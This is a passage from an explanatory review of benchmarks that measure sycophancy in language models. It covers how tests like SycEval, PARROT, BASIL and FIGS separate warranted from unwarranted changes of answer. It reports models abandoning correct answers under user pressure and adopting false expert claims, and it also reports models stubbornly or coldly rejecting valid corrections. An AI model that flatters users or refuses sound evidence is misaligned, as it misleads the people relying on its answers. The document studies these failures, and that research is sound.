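*SycoBench-600* (Sinha, 2026) measures selectivity directly, using 600 multiple-choice items in eight subject areas. The model should keep its answer when the user expresses doubt, claims authority or suggests a wrong answer, but accept the user's suggestion when it is right. Each kind of pressure comes in three wordings, so that the results don't depend on a single phrase.

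Sinha tested seven widely used assistants and found that they differed greatly in resistance to pressure and in selectivity. A model that was willing to change its answer was not necessarily selective. The 600 items share only 272 underlying questions, so the results are less precise than they would be with 600 unrelated questions.

An earlier test, SycEval, by Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025), separates changes toward the correct answer from changes away from it. The researchers asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro questions about mathematics and medicine, then objected to the answers. The objections ranged from a bare "I think you are wrong" to one with an invented citation. The models changed a wrong answer to a right one in 43.52% of cases, which the researchers called progressive sycophancy, and a right answer to a wrong one in 14.66%, which they called regressive sycophancy.

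SycEval's overall sycophancy rate of 58% combines regressive changes, from right answers to wrong ones, with changes from wrong to right, which make up three-quarters of the total. This penalizes models for accepting good corrections. A model that got 60% of its first answers right, accepted every valid correction and rejected every invalid one would have a sycophancy rate of 40%, while a model that never changed its answers would score zero, the best possible result. Yang and colleagues counted only regressive changes, since a change to the right answer is not clearly an error, but on that measure the model with good judgment and the stubborn one would both score zero.

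Selectivity can't be worked out from SycEval's two headline figures, because both are shares of all cases. It depends on how many first answers were right:

| First answers that were right | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 62% | 49% | 13 points |
| 50% | 87% | 29% | 58 points |

#### Wording that mimics selectivity

Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, reran parts of SycEval on three small open models and varied whether the user's objection named an answer. Naming one raised the share of replies that matched the user's answer by 14 to 49 percentage points, depending on the model and the question format.

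SycEval did not keep this constant, because its two mildest objections named an answer when they came before the model's reply but not when they came after it. SycEval found more sycophancy on the mathematics questions when the objection came first (61.75% against 56.52%). When Gupta and colleagues named an answer in both versions, the early objection had the weaker effect in three of five comparisons.

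The same mistake could produce a false selectivity score. Suppose a model adopts 60% of the answers users name and abandons its own answer 20% of the time when users only express doubt, whether or not the users are right. If the correct challenges in a test name an answer and the incorrect ones only express doubt, the model appears to have a selectivity of 40 points, although its real selectivity is zero.

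Even the placement of the formatting instructions can change how models compare. When Gupta and colleagues moved the instructions from the objection to the original question, one model gave in 19 points more often and another gave in 8 points less often on the same 36 questions.

### Challenges that contain no information

A user who only asks "Are you sure?" tells the model nothing about the right answer, but the question may still prompt it to find its own mistake. Ook Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, tested this with four small open models. Each model answered a question with four options, heard that the user doubted the answer, and wrote a reply before giving its final choice. Lee varied the maximum length of that reply, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. These are the results for three of the models on general knowledge questions:

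| Model | Reply limit | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 96 | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1,024 | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 96 | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,024 | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 256 | 16.9% | 27.3% | +1.2 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 1,024 | 19.7% | 33.7% | +2.2 |

When Qwen3-4B had room to reason in longer replies, it abandoned more right answers under challenge than it did with short replies, but it also corrected over three times as many mistakes, so the challenge improved its accuracy. Counting only the abandoned right answers would have made longer replies seem harmful. The changes in accuracy for OLMo-2, and for Qwen3-4B with short replies, could be due to chance.

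Random switching would not produce these numbers. With four options, a model that switched at random would lose every right answer it changed and fix only a third of the wrong ones it changed, so its correction rate would be a third of its abandonment rate. With long replies, Qwen3-4B's correction rate was three times its abandonment rate.

Whether a challenge helps overall depends on how often the model was right to begin with. Let *p* be its initial accuracy, *f* the share of wrong answers it fixes and *g* the share of right answers it gives up:

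change in accuracy = (1 − *p*) × *f* − *p* × *g*

The change is positive when *p* is below *f* / (*f* + *g*). For Qwen3-4B with long replies, that threshold is 0.432 / (0.432 + 0.136), or 76%, and the model started at 66%. OLMo-2 started at 76.6% on an easier set of science questions, slightly above its threshold of 74.2%, and lost 1.2 points, though that loss could be due to chance. A model can therefore respond to challenges in the same way on two tests but appear to benefit on one and suffer on the other.

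#### Suppressing sycophancy and correction together

Lee also tried activation steering, which alters a model's internal activity as it runs. When Qwen3-4B had to answer without reasoning first, steering cut the share of right answers the model abandoned from 6.1% to zero. But the share of wrong answers it corrected also fell, from 13.8% to 1.5%, and accuracy stayed the same. Measuring only abandoned right answers would have made steering look completely successful.

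The side effect can also appear in conversations where sycophancy was rare. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) studied a model that agreed sycophantically 93% of the time when the user wrote casually and 5% when the wording was neutral. Steering against sycophancy reduced the model's agreement with correct factual statements by 3% with casual wording and by 30% with neutral wording. A developer who checked for unwarranted disagreement only in the casual conversations, where sycophancy was common, would have missed most of it.

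### Tests in which the user is never right

Some tests have categories that seem to cover overcorrection but don't. Çelebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni, in *PARROT*, asked 22 models 1,302 multiple-choice questions twice, once plainly and once with a confident but false claim from a supposed expert. They sorted each pair of answers into one of eight categories:

| Category | First answer | Answer after the false claim |
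|---|---|---|
| Robust correct | Right | Right |
| Sycophantic compliance | Right | The user's wrong answer |
| Eroded correctness | Right | Some other wrong answer |
| Reinforced error | The user's wrong answer | Unchanged |
| Convergent error | Some other wrong answer | The user's wrong answer |
| Stubborn error | Some other wrong answer | Unchanged |
| Confused drift | Wrong | A different wrong answer, not the user's |
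| Self-correction | Wrong | Right |

In a "stubborn error", the model is wrong but correctly rejects a user's suggestion that is also wrong, though the name suggests that it refused a valid correction. In a "self-correction", the model finds the right answer despite the user's wrong suggestion. Neither category measures how a model responds to a user who is right.

The categories are more useful for describing how models fail under false claims. GPT-4 adopted the user's wrong answer 80% of the time. It gave up a right answer to do so in 54% of all cases, and swapped one wrong answer for another in 17%. GPT-5 adopted the user's wrong answer only 4% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 11% of the time.

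GPT-5's accuracy rose from 92% to 93% when the user made a false claim. The change is small enough to be chance, but distrusting the user can raise a model's score in this test because the user's option is never correct. A model guessing among four options is right 25% of the time, or 33% if it always avoids the user's option. A third round in which the expert names the correct option would show whether low follow rates come from good judgment or general distrust.

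SycoDrift, the test Bhattacharjee and colleagues used to compare models trained on different rubrics, has a similar gap. None of its 3,298 messages contains a claim labeled valid. Adding valid claims would not be enough, because the main measure flags inappropriate agreement, not strong challenges to valid claims.

This makes some SycoDrift results hard to interpret. Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points, while a long, unrelated analytical text lowered it slightly. The profile may have impaired the models' judgment, or it may have made them agree more with everyone, including users who were right. The decrease is ambiguous in the same way. The researchers could add valid claims on the same subjects and compare average scores on their seven-step agreeability scale. A selective model would score much higher on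 the valid claims than on the invalid ones, while a contrarian model would score low on both.

### When the user supplies evidence

Users often give reasons, which the model has to judge along with the answer. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) introduced CoPE-Bench, which combines unsupported pressure from a user with a passage that contradicts the model's first answer. In the hardest version, the model's first answer, the user's answer and the passage's answer are all different. The benchmark counts it as stubbornness if the model repeats its first answer, sycophancy if it adopts the user's answer, and success if it switches to the passage's answer.

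Three distinct answers make the two faults easy to tell apart. But the passages are deliberately false, so the test also counts a model as stubborn when it correctly rejects one. The stubbornness score measures whether a model follows the text it receives rather than whether it accepts a true correction.

*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tests assistants in 500 scenarios. In each, another model plays a user over five messages and adapts to the assistant's replies. One rule requires the assistant to keep a well-supported position when the user merely insists. Another requires it to change position when new evidence warrants it, so an assistant breaks this rule if it refuses to agree with a user whose evidence is sound.

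In their running example, a team lead believes that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose. The missed deadline doesn't prove this, and the assistant should say so however often the team lead repeats the accusation. If the team lead then produces a verified message in which the colleague admits it, the assistant should accept the accusation. Only the evidence changes between the two points, so an assistant that always agrees or always disagrees with the team lead will be wrong at one of them.

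The overall sycophancy score combines both kinds of failure with violations of five other rules, on matters such as excessive praise. Only about one scenario in seven targets the rule on updating, so a stubborn model could still score well. But the judge records which rules a model broke, so researchers can separate the two kinds of failure. Pulipaka and colleagues found that models told to prioritize accuracy tended to become cold and dismissive of users' feelings. Coldness is a different fault from unwarranted disagreement, since a cold model can still agree with everything true that the user says.

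### When the user's opinion is itself evidence

A user's opinion can be informative even without supporting reasons. If a negotiator thinks a deal is close, an assistant should probably become a little more confident that it is. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) tried to separate this kind of reasonable update from sycophancy. They asked models for probabilities about how a conversation would end, whether an action was moral, and whether it was acceptable in a given culture.

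Each question came in three versions. One gave some evidence but no opinion, another added that a named third person believed the outcome would happen, and the last replaced that person with "I". A model that treats opinions as evidence should respond to the third person too. Any further shift when the opinion is the user's own is a sign of sycophancy. The table gives both shifts in log-odds:

| Model | Effect of a third person's opinion | Further effect when it is the user's |
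|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 |

About four-fifths of GPT-4o mini's shift also occurred when the opinion was a stranger's, so a test without the third-person version would have counted the whole shift as sycophancy. For the two Llama models, the whole shift depended on the opinion being the user's. A shift of 0.62 would move an estimate of 50% to 65%, while Claude Haiku's 0.07 would move it to about 52%.

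No model had a negative number in the last column, so none reacted against its users on average. Some individual replies could still have been contrarian.

Atwell and colleagues also checked whether the models' estimates were consistent with Bayes' rule. They asked each model how likely the outcome was before any evidence, and how likely the evidence would be if the outcome did or did not happen. Suppose a model thinks a deal has a 50% chance, and that a price cut is 80% likely if there will be a deal and 20% likely if there won't. After a price cut, its estimate should be:

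(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 80%

If the model's estimate rises from 70% to 82% after the user predicts a deal, the user's opinion has brought it closer to the target. Atwell and colleagues often found this pattern. Sycophancy tended to reduce errors when a model had reacted too little to the evidence and to increase them when it had reacted too much. They regard the improvement as accidental.

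The Bayesian target ignores the user's opinion, which is a problem if that opinion is informative. Suppose this user predicts a deal 80% of the time when there will be one and 20% of the time when there won't, and that the prediction adds information beyond the price cut. Bayes' rule then raises the odds of a deal from 4 to 1 to 16 to 1, or about 94%. A model that gave this answer would be reasoning correctly, but BASIL would count it as an error of 14 points. The comparison with a third person is therefore better evidence of sycophancy than the comparison with the target.

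### Disputes told from both sides

Lech Mazur's sycophancy benchmark doesn't use an answer key. A model reads about the same dispute twice, with each party in turn telling the story in the first person. If it judges the dispute on its merits, it should side with the same party both times. The benchmark counts how often the model sides with both narrators, which is sycophantic, and how often it rejects both, which is contrarian.

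Comparing the two verdicts on each dispute reveals contradictions that an overall average can hide. Suppose a model judges 100 disputes, each narrated once by each party. It backs both narrators in 15 disputes, rejects both in 15 and is consistent in the other 70. It sides with the narrator in exactly half of its 200 verdicts, which looks unbiased, although it contradicted itself in 30 disputes. However, a consistent model can still favor the wrong party, and some changes of verdict may be reasonable if the two accounts emphasize different facts.

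### From testing models to testing raters

Most of these tests use questions with known answers, where it is easiest to tell warranted from unwarranted pushback. Some are narrower still. Vennemeyer and colleagues, for example, included equal numbers of true and false user claims but kept only facts that the model already knew. Their test can show whether a model disputes things it knows to be true, but not whether it will learn from a user who knows more.

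The tests also measure how models behave, which is poor evidence of what raters prefer. Researchers could test raters with the same questions by asking them to choose between a response that accepts the user's correction and one that rejects it.

They would need to report more than selectivity, because it doesn't reveal a taste for pushback. Consider two raters:

| Rater | Chooses acceptance, user right | Chooses acceptance, user wrong | Selectivity | *b* (taste for pushback) |
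|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 30% | 50 points | −0.27 |
| Second | 70% | 20% | 50 points | +0.27 |

Both distinguish right from wrong corrections equally well, but the first leans toward agreement and the second toward pushback.
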